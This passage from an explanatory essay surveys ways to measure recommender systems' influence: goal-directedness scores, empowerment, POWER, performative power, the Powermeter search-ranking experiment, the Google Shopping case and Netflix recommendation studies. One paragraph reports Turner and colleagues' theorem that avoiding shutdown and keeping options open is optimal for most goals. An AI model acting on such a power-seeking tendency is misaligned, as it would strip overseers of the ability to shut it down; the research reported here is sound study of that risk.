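Flint also asks how easily a small change could give a system a different target. A tree would need new DNA in all its cells to grow leaves of another shape, but a robot might need only a few altered memory cells. Recommenders are like the robot, because reversing the sign of one weight in the scoring formula would make the same ranker promote posts that nobody likes.

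The essay doesn't combine these properties into a number. A platform could measure how quickly clicks recover after a disturbance, but the result would depend on which disturbance the experimenters chose. Filan had hoped for a definition that someone could check by reading an algorithm's code without running it, but knew of none when later reviewing the bottle-cap post.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

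MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, did produce a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. The calculation has four steps:

1. Describe what the system observes, what actions it can take and how they affect the utility it may be pursuing.
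2. For each level of average utility that the system could reach, find the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible in every other respect. (A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation.)
3. From this set, take the policy that best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Calculate how much better it predicts than a guess that treats all actions as equally likely.

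The second step avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its level of competence, so a clumsy system can still count as goal-directed. For a single decision, these policies all have the same form:

P(action) is proportional to e<sup>β × expected utility</sup>

When β is zero, the policy chooses actions at random. As β grows, it picks the best action more reliably. A negative β makes it favour the worst actions.

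In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right and runs toward it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. The policy with β = ln 2 also goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, so it predicts the mouse best. It assigns the mouse's actions an average log-probability of −0.50 nats, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, which is the maximum for a choice between two actions.

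The units of utility don't affect the score, because doubling the value of the cheese halves the best β. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 1 bit, the same as one that always runs toward it, although MacDermott and colleagues note that one could add a minus sign for systems that do worse than chance.

The ranker that always finds the best of 500 near-identical videos, with click probabilities between 4.0% and 4.1%, scores 9 bits per showing, the maximum for 500 options. If it picked at random from the best 50, it would score 2.9 bits. If its predictions were worthless, it would score zero, even though its selection strength would still be 9 bits. The measure therefore captures whether the selection is aimed at clicks, but not how many clicks the ranker gains, since a gap of 0.1 percentage points counts as much as a gap of 50 percentage points.

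MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent has to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. They first tested agents that made between 10% and 90% of their moves at random and the rest optimally. The score fell toward zero as the share of random moves rose. For optimal agents, the score also fell when they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, because when many routes lead to success, success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

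### When nobody knows the goal

The paper also covers the case where the goal is unknown. For example, someone may suspect that a content recommender is trying to influence users' preferences but not know in which direction. The calculation then tries many utility functions and keeps the highest score. In CliffWorld, a small neural network represented the possible utility functions. This version of the score stayed high for the larger goals, because the agents always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal described their behaviour better than the official one. The search can miss the best-fitting goal, so the score it finds is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

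An investigator still has to choose which variables to test as possible goals. Every system that behaves predictably is perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions, so testing whether a ranker aims to show the videos it shows would be pointless. Clicks or users' later interests would be better candidates. One of the paper's theorems may help with distant goals. If a system can affect next month's outcome only through tomorrow's state of the world, it must look at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow's state as toward next month's outcome. A recommender that increased future viewing by changing people's tastes should therefore show signs of aiming at those tastes much earlier, provided that the investigator can measure them and that the recommender affects future viewing only through them.

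A high score can also be misleading. On a platform where angry posts get the most clicks, a ranker built to raise clicks will behave much like one built to raise anger. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the situation might separate real goals from spurious ones. In this example, one could find users who click more on calm posts and check what the ranker shows them.

Logs of what the system did aren't enough, because the calculation also requires knowing what other policies would have achieved. A platform could learn this by showing some items at random, but outsiders usually can't. The paper also warns that the calculation may be intractable for large problems, and CliffWorld has only 40 squares.

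Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. In their example, a mouse in a maze without cheese scores zero whether it is searching desperately or just wandering, because all its routes are equally good. A recommender whose users never click would score zero for the same reason. A low score can therefore mean that the system lacks the goal or that it lacks the means to achieve it. Rajcic and Søgaard mention an alternative by Tom Everitt and co-workers, who first test a system's capabilities and then assess how much it applies them to a goal.

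They also point out that goals can be more or less specific, since a mouse may want this cheese or any cheese. They add that the standard model has only one agent. When two mice race for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. Recommenders have this problem too, because creators change their videos in response to the ranker while the ranker learns from the videos.

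Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. This seems right, and MacDermott and colleagues partly concede it when they describe their score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. Such a score can still be useful for a recommender. The official objective is written in the code, so the question is whether some other goal predicts the system's behaviour better, and a measure of fit can help answer that.

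### What the system could do

A system can pursue a goal single-mindedly and still have very little influence. Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures influence regardless of goals. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, defines it as the channel capacity from an agent's actions to what its sensors register later. This capacity is the largest number of bits the agent could send by encoding a message in its actions, to be read from the later sensor values. Empowerment depends on what the agent could do, so an agent that never moves may still have high empowerment.

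When the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach (*The Geometry of Empowerment*, 2026). A ranker that can put any of 500 videos on the screen has about 9 bits of empowerment over the screen. It has much less over whether the user clicks, because the user's response is uncertain and has only two possible values.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, reintroduced goals but considered many at once. Their quantity, POWER, is the reward per step that an agent could achieve by pursuing a goal optimally, averaged over many possible goals and excluding the reward for its starting state. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. At a dead end, the agent has no choice of state, so POWER is 1/2. If it can choose between two states and stay in the one it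 chooses, POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. If it can choose among *n* such states, POWER is *n*/(*n* + 1).

The same formula can be applied to clicks, with "click" and "no click" as the two states. Someone who could only influence the click probability would have:

POWER = 1/2 + (highest click probability − lowest click probability)/6

The 6 arises because the two random rewards differ by 1/3 on average, and the best choice of video shifts the click probability by half the available range compared with the midpoint. Here are the results for the ranker with 500 near-copies and for another that always picks the better of two videos, with click probabilities of 20% and 2%:

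| Measure | 500 near-copies | Two different videos |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness toward clicks | 9 bits | 1 bit |
| Empowerment over the screen | 9 bits | 1 bit |
| Empowerment over clicks | 0.000005 bits | 0.07 bits |
| POWER over the screen | 0.998 | 0.667 |
| POWER over clicks | 0.5002 | 0.53 |

The ranking of the two systems reverses when we measure control over clicks instead of control over the screen. A system can also have enormous empowerment and no goal-directedness, as would a program that typed random commands with full access to a computer and the internet. A click ranker is close to the opposite, since it consistently pursues one goal but can only choose what to show.

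POWER depends on which goals go into the average. Turner and colleagues point out that even a dead end has the highest possible POWER if all the goals reward being there. Their main theorems avoid this by comparing the options in an environment. If going right leads to a copy of everything on the left plus some extra options, going right is optimal for more goals than going left. It follows that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, staying active and keeping options open is optimal for most goals.

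This tendency depends on how much weight the agent gives future reward. In the worked example, it disappears when the agent considers only the next step, because both directions are equally likely to offer the best immediate reward. A ranker that maximizes the chance of a click on the current item also considers only the next step. A ranker that maximizes the number of days a user returns over the next month looks further ahead, although it may still lack any action that would affect its own shutdown. The theorems also concern optimal policies, and extending them to the policies that real systems learn was left to future work.

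### Influence over things that don't matter

Empowerment counts all influence equally, including influence that is useless for every goal. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) illustrates this with a person who has one of four goals and three steps in which to act. A robot assistant can connect the person to a board of seven switches or to the four goals, but not both. With the switches connected, the person can flip one or none at each step. These eight options per step give 9 bits of empowerment over three steps, but no goal is attainable. With the goals connected, empowerment is 3.7 bits, and the person can attain any of the four. An assistant that maximized the person's empowerment would connect the switches.

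The example suggests that users of a feed could have plenty of empowerment but little ability to get what they want from it. An app might offer dozens of colour themes and layouts but no effective way to see fewer diet videos.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that empowerment is an upper limit on "goal revelation", the amount an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. The limit held in all 50,000 of their randomly generated situations. But when they grouped the situations into sets of 50, the situation with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in only 57.8% of sets. These simulations contained no useless switches, so the two measures could agree less often in real settings.

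They also give a lower bound on goal revelation that a platform could estimate from its logs. It compares how often people get what they are looking for with how often a session would satisfy a randomly chosen goal. Suppose people come to an app for one of ten kinds of video and find it 60% of the time, while a typical session contains two of the ten kinds. A session would then satisfy a random goal 20% of the time, and the bound is 0.55 bits. The platform would have to know what people were looking for, which it can't tell from clicks alone. It would also need to check that people succeed more often than chance, because an app that reliably gave them the wrong kind of video would reveal their goals too.

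### Coupling and compression

Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, propose measuring how tightly a system and its environment are connected. Their "bi-predictability" is:

(information that the state and action give about the next state) ÷ (entropy of the state + entropy of the action + entropy of the next state)

It can't exceed 0.5 outside quantum physics. In the experiments, a simulated double pendulum, which takes no actions, scored about 0.48, close to the limit. Trained agents controlling a simulated running robot averaged 0.33.

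The proposal's practical use is to detect when something has gone wrong. Hafez and colleagues disturbed the robot in 168 trials, for example by changing gravity or adding noise to its sensors. Monitoring bi-predictability and three related quantities detected 89% of the disturbances, while monitoring the reward detected 44%. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, since any of four signals could trigger a detection, and the detection rates exclude runs whose readings were unstable before the disturbance.

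Bi-predictability can give a better optimizer a lower score. The two equally common types of user click on the right video 20% of the time and the wrong one 2% of the time. If the ranker chooses at random, knowing the user's type and the video helps predict the click, and bi-predictability is 0.027. If the ranker always chooses correctly, every user has the same 20% chance of clicking, so knowing the type and the video no longer helps, and bi-predictability falls to zero.

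Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, measure how many bits someone would need to specify a target, such as the answer to a question, to a receiver who has access to the system. The value of a component is the number of bits it saves. They tested this on language models combined with tools. In 100 chess games, a list of legal moves reduced the number of bits needed per move from 9.8 to 6.5. Ruling out illegal moves can only make the legal ones more probable, so some saving was guaranteed, but its size was not. In a question-answering test, relevant documents reduced the number of bits needed per answer from 24.5 to 6.2, while irrelevant documents reduced it only to 21.5.

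Counting bits shows progress long before a system succeeds. A component that raises the probability of success from 2<sup>−100</sup> to 2<sup>−10</sup> would barely change the measured success rate, but it saves 90 bits. Qin and Zhang describe their experiments as small and caution against extrapolating the numbers to deployed systems.

The method would be easy to apply to a recommender's separate inputs. If a list of popular videos gives the next video a user clicks a probability of 1 in 1,000, and adding the user's watch history raises it to 1 in 50, the history adds 4.3 bits. Like the click probability in the pizzeria's ad auction, though, this figure measures how well the click can be predicted, not whether the feed caused it.

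## Performative power: from definition to an experiment on search engines

The most direct way to find out whether a feed causes clicks is to change the feed and see whether the clicks change. Performative power extends this idea from one change to every change a platform could make. The definition by Hardt and colleagues is:

performative power = sup over all *f* in *F* of the average, over all people *u*, of E[dist(z(*u*), z<sub>*f*</sub>(*u*))]

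Suppose the people are viewers of a video app, and z(*u*) is the number of minutes viewer *u* spends on true-crime videos each day. *F* is the set of algorithms the platform could deploy instead of the current one, and z<sub>*f*</sub>(*u*) is the time the same viewer would spend on those videos under algorithm *f*. The distance is the absolute difference in minutes. E averages over chance variation, such as a viewer having a busy day. The supremum, "sup", is the largest value that the algorithms in *F* reach or approach.

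Here is an invented case with three viewers and two alternative algorithms:

| Viewer | Now | Under A | Under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 min | 30 min | 15 min |
| Ben | 30 min | 10 min | 35 min |
| Cal | 20 min | 20 min | 25 min |
| Average watch time | 20 min | 20 min | 25 min |
| Average distance from now | – | 13.3 min | 5 min |

The platform's performative power is 13.3 minutes. This figure comes from algorithm A, even though A does not change average watch time. An A/B test that compared only the averages would show no effect from A.

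The current algorithm serves as the default, so there is no need to imagine a world without the platform. But the analyst has to choose *F*, and this choice matters as much as the choice of default does when measuring in bits. If *F* includes shutting down the app, performative power is at least 20 minutes, the whole of current viewing. If *F* includes only swaps of neighbouring videos, it may be close to zero. Hardt and colleagues leave open how best to choose *F* for a given market.

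### Learning and steering

The definition grew out of research on predictions that change what they predict. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that a published economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. *Performative Prediction* gives two examples. A forecast of light traffic attracts drivers to the road and proves wrong. A prediction that someone will like a video leads the platform to show it prominently, which makes a click more likely.

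Performative risk is a model's average error on the data that people produce after the model is deployed. Unlike standard machine learning, it doesn't assume that the data stay the same whichever model a company deploys.

Suppose a platform predicts a single click probability for a video and displays the video more prominently when the prediction is higher. The actual click probability is 20% plus 0.6 times the prediction. The error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 for a click and 0 for no click.

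| Prediction | Actual click probability | Error after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

If the platform starts by predicting 90%, it observes a click rate of 74%. It retrains to predict 74%, observes 64.4%, and keeps going until it approaches 50%. At 50%, the prediction matches the observed click rate, so further retraining changes nothing. *Performative Prediction* calls such a model performatively stable and compares it to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never contradict it. In this example, though, the stable model has the largest error of any prediction. Predictions of 0% and 100% do better because they push viewers toward more predictable behaviour.

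The error after deployment has two parts:

error after deployment = error on existing data + change in error caused by deployment

Learning reduces the first part by fitting the existing data better, while steering reduces the second by changing the data. If the platform moves from 50% to 100%, the new model has an error of 0.50 on the existing data, because half the showings got no click. A platform that tested models only on old data would reject the new model, even though its error after deployment is only 0.20.

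The distinction between learning and steering also applies when the objective is clicks or revenue instead of accuracy. According to Hardt and colleagues, a firm that trains on historical data is learning, while one that selects models by A/B test takes people's reactions into account and can therefore steer them. YouTube's outer loop selects configurations by A/B test, so it could favour one that changes viewers' habits even if no engineer intended it. The change would have to improve the measured objective before the test ended.

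### How much a firm can gain by steering

Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power has little to gain from steering:

PR(SL) ≤ PR(PO) + 4*LP*

PR is performative risk. SL is the model that supervised learning finds, which fits the existing data best, and PO is the performatively optimal model, which has the lowest performative risk. *P* is performative power, and *L* is the most the error can change per unit of change in people's data.

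The existing data may come from any model the firm deployed in the past. These data and the data that a new model would produce are each within *P* of what people do now, so they are at most 2*P* apart. Switching from one to the other changes a model's error by at most 2*LP*. The bound follows in three steps:

1. SL's error after deployment is at most 2*LP* higher than its error on the existing data.
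2. On the existing data, SL does at least as well as PO.
3. PO's error on the existing data is at most 2*LP* higher than its error after deployment.

The bound can be very loose. In the click example, a platform that currently predicts 50% can move the click probability by at most 30 percentage points, so *P* is 0.3, and *L* is 1. The bound therefore allows a gain of up to 1.2, even though the error can't exceed 1 and the true gain from steering is 0.05. If *P* were 0.01, the bound would be informative, because steering could gain at most 0.04. Measuring performative power can therefore rule out large gains from steering when that power is low, but it can't show that a firm gains anything.

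A firm without performative power has to take people's behaviour as given. *Performative Prediction* compares such a firm to a price taker, the economists' term for a seller too small to affect the market price.

### Monopoly, personalization and competition

Hardt and colleagues studied how market conditions affect performative power using a model in which people change something about themselves to get a favourable decision from an algorithm. Suppose a recommendation is worth $100 to a video creator, and another platform offers $70 without any extra effort. The creator will spend up to $30 on changing a video to suit the first platform, but would spend up to $100 if there were no alternative. In the model, the limit on performative power is proportional to how much more the platform offers than the alternatives, so a platform that offers no more than they do has no power.

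Personalization increases performative power. Suppose the platform recommends only videos above a minimum length. Creators whose videos are already long enough don't need to change, and those whose videos are far too short give up, so the rule affects only the creators in between. If the platform set a separate minimum for each creator, it could push them all to lengthen their videos as much as they are willing to.

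Competition can reduce performative power to zero. If two platforms are perfect substitutes, people choose the one that demands less, so both platforms end up setting the lowest standard they can without losing money. This resembles Bertrand competition, in which two firms selling identical goods drive the price down to cost. The result depends on counting only algorithms that don't lose the firm money, and on the services being interchangeable. Social networks are not easily interchangeable, because people want to be where their friends are.

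Many small firms can also have the power of a monopoly if they all collude, for instance because they have the same owners, even though each firm alone has almost no power.

### The Powermeter experiment

Performative power is easiest to measure where a platform displays items in a fixed order. If moving an item from the first slot to the second changes how often people click on it, the platform could make that change for everyone, so its performative power is at least as large as the effect. This assumes that what one person sees doesn't affect what another clicks. Hardt and colleagues applied the argument to a 2015 study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam. In that study, moving an ad from the second slot to the first raised its clicks per showing by 0.0048, a 21% increase over the second-slot average of 0.0233.

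Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, ran an experiment on ordinary search results without cooperation from the search engines. They built a Chrome extension called Powermeter. When a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page, picked an arrangement at random, rearranged the results and showed them. This took about 40 milliseconds, too little time for people to notice. If the participant repeated a search, the extension used the same arrangement again.

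On Google, the extension used seven arrangements of the page, including the unchanged one. Three swapped two of the top three results. One hid the shopping boxes, which show products with pictures, and another hid both the boxes and the ads at the top. The last hid the boxes and ads and swapped the first two results. On Bing, the extension only swapped the first two results. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the sites that people visited.

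The experiment ran from September 2023 to January 2024 with 85 participants and collected 56,971 clicks, one for each recorded search. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues discarded each person's first four days, in case people behaved differently while the experiment was new to them, and removed searches where the extension couldn't reliably identify the results. This left 45,625 clicks, 98.9% of them on Google.

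| Change to a Google results page | Fall in clicks on the original first result |
|---|---|
| Moved down one place | 42% |
| Moved down two places | more than 50% |
| Shopping box added | 23% |
| Shopping box and ads added | 44% |
| Shopping box added and result moved down one place | 53% |
| Shopping box and ads added and result moved down one place | 66% |

In the first row, the result's share of clicks fell from 43% to 24%. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues report this relative fall as 42% in their summary and 44% in their detailed results. The last four rows cover only searches where Google would normally show a shopping box. The extension could not add anything to a page, so these figures come from working backwards. The last row compares pages with boxes and ads hidden to pages that kept them but had the first two results swapped.

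Whichever result was on top got the most clicks on average, so people were partly following the order and not just looking for the best result. But the order wasn't arbitrary, because Google's own first choice got more clicks in the top position than its second or third choice did when the extension moved one of them there.

The effect was also larger for searches with more candidate results. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues suspect that the top results of these searches are closer in relevance, so position can matter more. They don't present this pattern as causal because they had not randomized the number of candidates.

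### Why the results are lower bounds

Powermeter tested only a few mild changes, whereas a search engine could move a result to the third page or remove it altogether. The estimates also measure clicks on one result at a time, averaged over all searches. If a swap increased clicks on the first result in some searches and reduced them in others, these effects would partly cancel, although both are changes in behaviour.

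However, the bound applies to people like the 85 participants, a convenience sample of trusted contacts whom the researchers recruited in person or by email. The large number of clicks makes the estimates for these people fairly precise but can't show whether others behave the same way. The European Commission's earlier finding of a similar-sized effect in the United Kingdom, for a move of two places, provides some support. The Bing results rest on only about 600 searches. The 66% figure also rests on far fewer clicks than the headline result, at most about 1,800 divided among the arrangements, because shopping boxes appeared in only 3.2% of searches.

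Another assumption is that a rearranged page doesn't change how people treat later pages. This is plausible for small changes that nobody notices. But if a search engine put worse results first every day, people might learn to scroll down or switch to a competitor, and the long-run effect could be smaller than the measured one. The Commission had to stop a similar experiment on Bing after a week because users were sensitive to the loss of quality.

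The percentages are shares of clicks, not of searches, because Powermeter recorded a search only when the participant clicked on something. Results pages have also changed since January 2024. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), users clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. This comparison is observational, and the summaries may appear mainly for questions that need fewer clicks anyway. If the summaries cause part of the difference, Google now has a way to redirect traffic that Powermeter didn't test.

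### The Google Shopping case

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues chose their arrangements with an antitrust case in mind. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison shopping service. Google Search had moved rival services down the results, often by several places, and displayed Google's own service in prominent boxes. Google appealed, objecting among other things to the Commission's data analysis, but the EU's Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 2024.

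What matters to a rival shopping service is how much of its total traffic Google can redirect. Power over clicks is only one factor in this, because some visitors arrive by other routes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues worked through a hypothetical case:

- 80% of visitors referred to the rival's site come from Google.
- In 70% of those visits, the site was one of the top two results.
- Google can redirect 66% of clicks from the first position, and a fifth less, or about 53%, from the second. To be cautious, they use the lower figure for both.

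The product 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53 is about 30% of the site's traffic. The 70% is an assumption, but the 80% is realistic, since the Commission found that up to 82% of traffic to comparison shopping services came through Google.

The 66% includes the effect of ads, which were not part of the conduct at issue. Using the 53% measured for boxes and a one-place demotion gives 24%. But Google often demoted its rivals by more than one place, which would raise the figure. Either way, a search engine with complete control over its results page would have little power over a shop whose customers mostly type in its web address.

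The dispute over Google's ranking has continued under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large platforms. In July 2026 the European Commission found in *Case DMA.100193* (2026) that Google Search still favoured Google's own services, including comparison shopping and flight search. *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the fine also covered restrictions in the Google Play app store.

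### Moving people without a goal

Ignoring the platform's objective makes performative power practical for outsiders to measure, but the result shows only how far a platform can move people, not how well it moves them toward a goal. Performative power is measured as a distance, so it doesn't capture the direction of the change. A platform that could double everyone's watch time and one that could only reduce it to zero would have the same performative power over watch time.

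Powermeter shows that Google could take 42% of clicks away from a result, but not that Google's actual ranking produces more clicks or more satisfied users than a simpler ranking would. It couldn't show that the ranking produces more clicks, because it didn't record searches that ended without one.

Performative power also does not measure harm. Hardt and colleagues treat a high value as a reason to investigate further and say that a finding of harm needs separate arguments. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) proposes rating systems on two scales, one for how strongly a model changes behaviour and one for how much the consequences matter. A system that moved millions of listeners from one pop song to another would rate high on the first scale and low on the second.

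A platform can also influence people by misinforming them about its algorithm. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) models institutions that lead people to respond to one model while using another to determine outcomes. For example, a video platform might announce that it rewards long videos but rank videos by something else. An investigator who considered only changes to the ranker would miss this influence, but the definition of performative power could cover it if *F* included announcements.

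### Choosing who sees whose posts

Some recent theory does give the platform a goal. Chitiva and Hernández (2026), in *Platform-Induced Coordination*, ask how far a platform could push its users' total activity toward a target if it could decide only who sees which posts, without editing posts or writing its own.

In their example, users are left-leaning or right-leaning and decide how strongly to take part in right-leaning politics. Each user wants to act in line with the general mood, their own leaning and what other people do. A post is evidence about the mood and about its author, because people usually post what they believe. A post with a larger audience influences each reader more, because readers know that others will react to it too.

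Chitiva and Hernández solve the model exactly. To get the highest total, the platform shows every right-leaning user's posts to everyone and hides all the others. To get the lowest, it does the reverse.

To illustrate their solution with invented numbers, suppose there are two users of each kind, 80% of posts match their author's leaning, and users give equal weight to their own ideal and to conformity. A user's ideal level of activity is the number of right-leaning posts, plus one if the user is right-leaning. If nobody sees anyone else's posts, the expected total activity is 10. The platform can raise it to 12.3 or lower it to 7.7. If everyone sees everything, the total is 10 again, because the two sides' influences cancel.

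The total depends only on how many people read each post, not on who they are. Four users can be connected in 4,096 ways, but these networks produce only 256 combinations of audience sizes. An auditor checking for this kind of steering would therefore need only each post's audience size and its author's leaning. But networks with the same total can still differ in how polarized or how well off their users are.

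These results assume that users don't draw conclusions from how the platform selects their feeds. If people realized that it was hiding left-leaning posts, they would discount what they saw, and the solution would no longer apply. The model also assumes that people don't choose their posts strategically. The model shows how a platform could steer a population with very limited tools, but experiments would be needed to measure the size of the effect in practice.

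### How much control users keep

Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent (2024), in *Push and Pull*, approach the question from the user's side. They want to measure attentional agency, which is people's ability to direct their attention according to their own goals. Their model has a user, a platform and an "advocate", such as an advertiser, who wants the user to see something. They define two fractions:

pull = value the user gets ÷ the most the platform could deliver to the user

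push = value the advocate gets ÷ the most the platform could deliver to the advocate

Suppose a screen has two positions, and the second gets half as much attention as the first. A friend's post is worth 10 to the user, a news story 6 and an ad 2. The ad is worth 8 to the advertiser, and the other two items are worth nothing to it. The best screen for the user has the friend's post first and the news second, which gives the user 10 + 3 = 13. If the platform replaces the news with the ad, the user gets 10 + 1 = 11 and the advertiser gets 4. Pull is then 11/13, or 85%, and push is 4/8, or 50%.

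Unlike performative power, these fractions take direction into account. A platform could calculate them without an experiment because it already estimates what each item is worth to each user, but outsiders would need access to the platform's model. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that platforms disclose the fractions, including differences between groups of users.

Both fractions are relative to what the platform knows and can do, which is a weakness. A platform that understands its users poorly would still score 100% for pull if it did the best it could for them. The estimates of value also come from behaviour, and Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that people's attention can conflict with their well-being, as in addiction. If a platform measures what users value by their clicks, a feed that maximizes clicks and carries no ads has a pull of 100%, even if users regret the time they spend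 on it.

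## Experiments that replace or freeze a recommender

Powermeter did not determine whether Google's ranking produces more clicks than a simpler one. A platform's owner can settle such questions by running the default, either by giving some users a cruder recommender or by using a holdback.

Replacing a good recommender is expensive, so a company may prefer to model the replacement and check the model with milder experiments. Netflix has done this, and has also run a holdback that froze its recommender for two months. Everyone who wrote up these two studies was a Netflix employee or paid contractor, and most of the first study's authors also held a financial stake in the company. Outsiders can't repeat either study without Netflix's data.

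### A model of Netflix with a cruder recommender

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, used 35 days of viewing records from early 2025. The records cover about two million users in the United States, who could choose among roughly 7,000 films and series. In the model, each user either picks one title a day or watches nothing:

V(title) = match between the user's tastes and the title + bonus if the homepage recommends it

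P(user picks the title) = e<sup>V(title)</sup> ÷ (1 + the sum of e<sup>V</sup> over all titles)

The 1 in the denominator represents the option of watching nothing. Each title has its own bonuses for filling the large banner at the top of the page and for appearing among the first 25 or the first 100 recommendations. The model infers a user's tastes from what they have watched, because genre and cast predict viewing poorly.

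Suppose there are only two titles, a thriller with e<sup>V</sup> = 0.5 and a comedy with e<sup>V</sup> = 0.3. If Netflix recommends the comedy and the bonus doubles its value to 0.6, the probabilities change as follows:

| | Comedy not recommended | Comedy recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 16.7% | 28.6% |
| Thriller | 27.8% | 23.8% |
| Nothing | 55.6% | 47.6% |

The comedy gains 11.9 percentage points. A third of this comes from the thriller, and the other two-thirds is extra viewing. Counting plays of recommended titles would therefore overstate how much the recommendation added to total viewing.

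The bonuses are hard to estimate because Netflix recommends titles to people who will probably like them, and those people would watch them more often than others even without the recommendation. But the recommender also shows some titles partly at random to learn about users, so two people with the same viewing history can see different homepages. Zielnicki and colleagues attribute the remaining difference in viewing to the recommendations. This works only if they account for all the information the recommender has about a user that also affects viewing. They got similar bonuses using data from a randomized experiment instead.

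They then simulated three replacements for the current recommender. Each showed the same number of titles, and users could still search or continue a series they had started. Engagement here means the probability that a user watches something on a given day.

| Replacement | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
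| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% |

Matrix factorization represents each user and each title as a short list of numbers learned from past viewing, and recommends titles whose numbers fit the user's. Netflix relied on this approach about ten years earlier. Concentration is the sum of the titles' squared shares of viewing, and it rises when people watch fewer titles.

If we set current engagement at 100, random recommendations would produce 84, a popularity list 88 and matrix factorization 96. The largest gain, 8 points, comes from replacing the popularity list, which is the same for everyone, with matrix factorization, an early form of personalization. A decade of further work added 4 points. Even so, Zielnicki and colleagues report that, by internal estimates, returning to matrix factorization would lose Netflix about as much as going from matrix factorization to a popularity list would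 have in 2015. Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt valued that loss at more than $1 billion in 2015.

Zielnicki and colleagues got the 4% figure from a plain, untuned version of matrix factorization that doesn't reproduce any system Netflix ran. A well-tuned version would probably have made the loss smaller. But they think all three losses are likely underestimates. The bonuses reflect users' trust in today's recommendations, and people who saw random titles every evening would probably stop paying attention to recommendations.

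Engagement on Netflix would fall by only 16% if recommendations were random. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) state in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* that recommendations drive about 80% of the 97 billion hours that people watched on Netflix in the first half of 2026. These figures are compatible because the 80% describes how people reached what they watched, while the 16% is the drop in how often they would watch anything. Many people would search for a title or settle for something else. Netflix also licenses or produces everything in its catalogue, so a random title there is a much better default than a random upload on a video-sharing site.

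### Checking the model with an experiment

To test the model, Zielnicki and colleagues ran a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million Netflix users each. For each group, they chose a category, such as films or unscripted shows, and displayed its titles more often, in place of a random selection of other titles. They did not give any users a fully random homepage for this study.

They used diversion ratios to compare the results with the model's predictions. When a title loses plays because the homepage shows it less, the diversion ratio to another title is the share of the lost plays that the other title picks up. In the two-title example, if the homepage stopped recommending the comedy, the diversion ratio would be one-third to the thriller and two-thirds to watching nothing.

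Zielnicki and colleagues fitted the model to a control group and used it to predict diversion ratios in the eight other groups. The predicted and measured ratios had a correlation of 0.86 and an R² of 0.73. The comparison included diversion to watching nothing, which matters most for the estimates of total engagement.

This is good evidence that the model captures the effects of modest changes. However, the experiment altered the homepage about as much as Netflix's routine tests do, and a random homepage would be a far more drastic change, so the 16% figure is an extrapolation. The 4% figure for matrix factorization probably involves less extrapolation, since that system would also show people titles suited to their tastes.

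When Zielnicki and colleagues fitted the model to only 1% of the users, its R² on the experimental results was nearly 60% lower. A researcher who persuaded 20,000 people to donate their viewing histories would thus get a much less reliable model, and would also not know what each homepage had shown.

### Selection, exposure and targeting

Someone who gets a recommendation for a title is much more likely to watch it than an average user who doesn't. Zielnicki and colleagues split this gap into three parts:

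- Selection is how much more likely the chosen users are to watch the title even without a recommendation.
- Exposure is how much a recommendation raises an average user's probability of watching it.
- Targeting is how much more a recommendation raises the chosen users' probability than an average user's.

Here is an invented title, with the number of plays per 10,000 users on one day:

| | Not recommended | Recommended |
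|---|---|---|
| Average users | 10 | 18 |
| Users whom Netflix chooses for this title | 72 | 130 |

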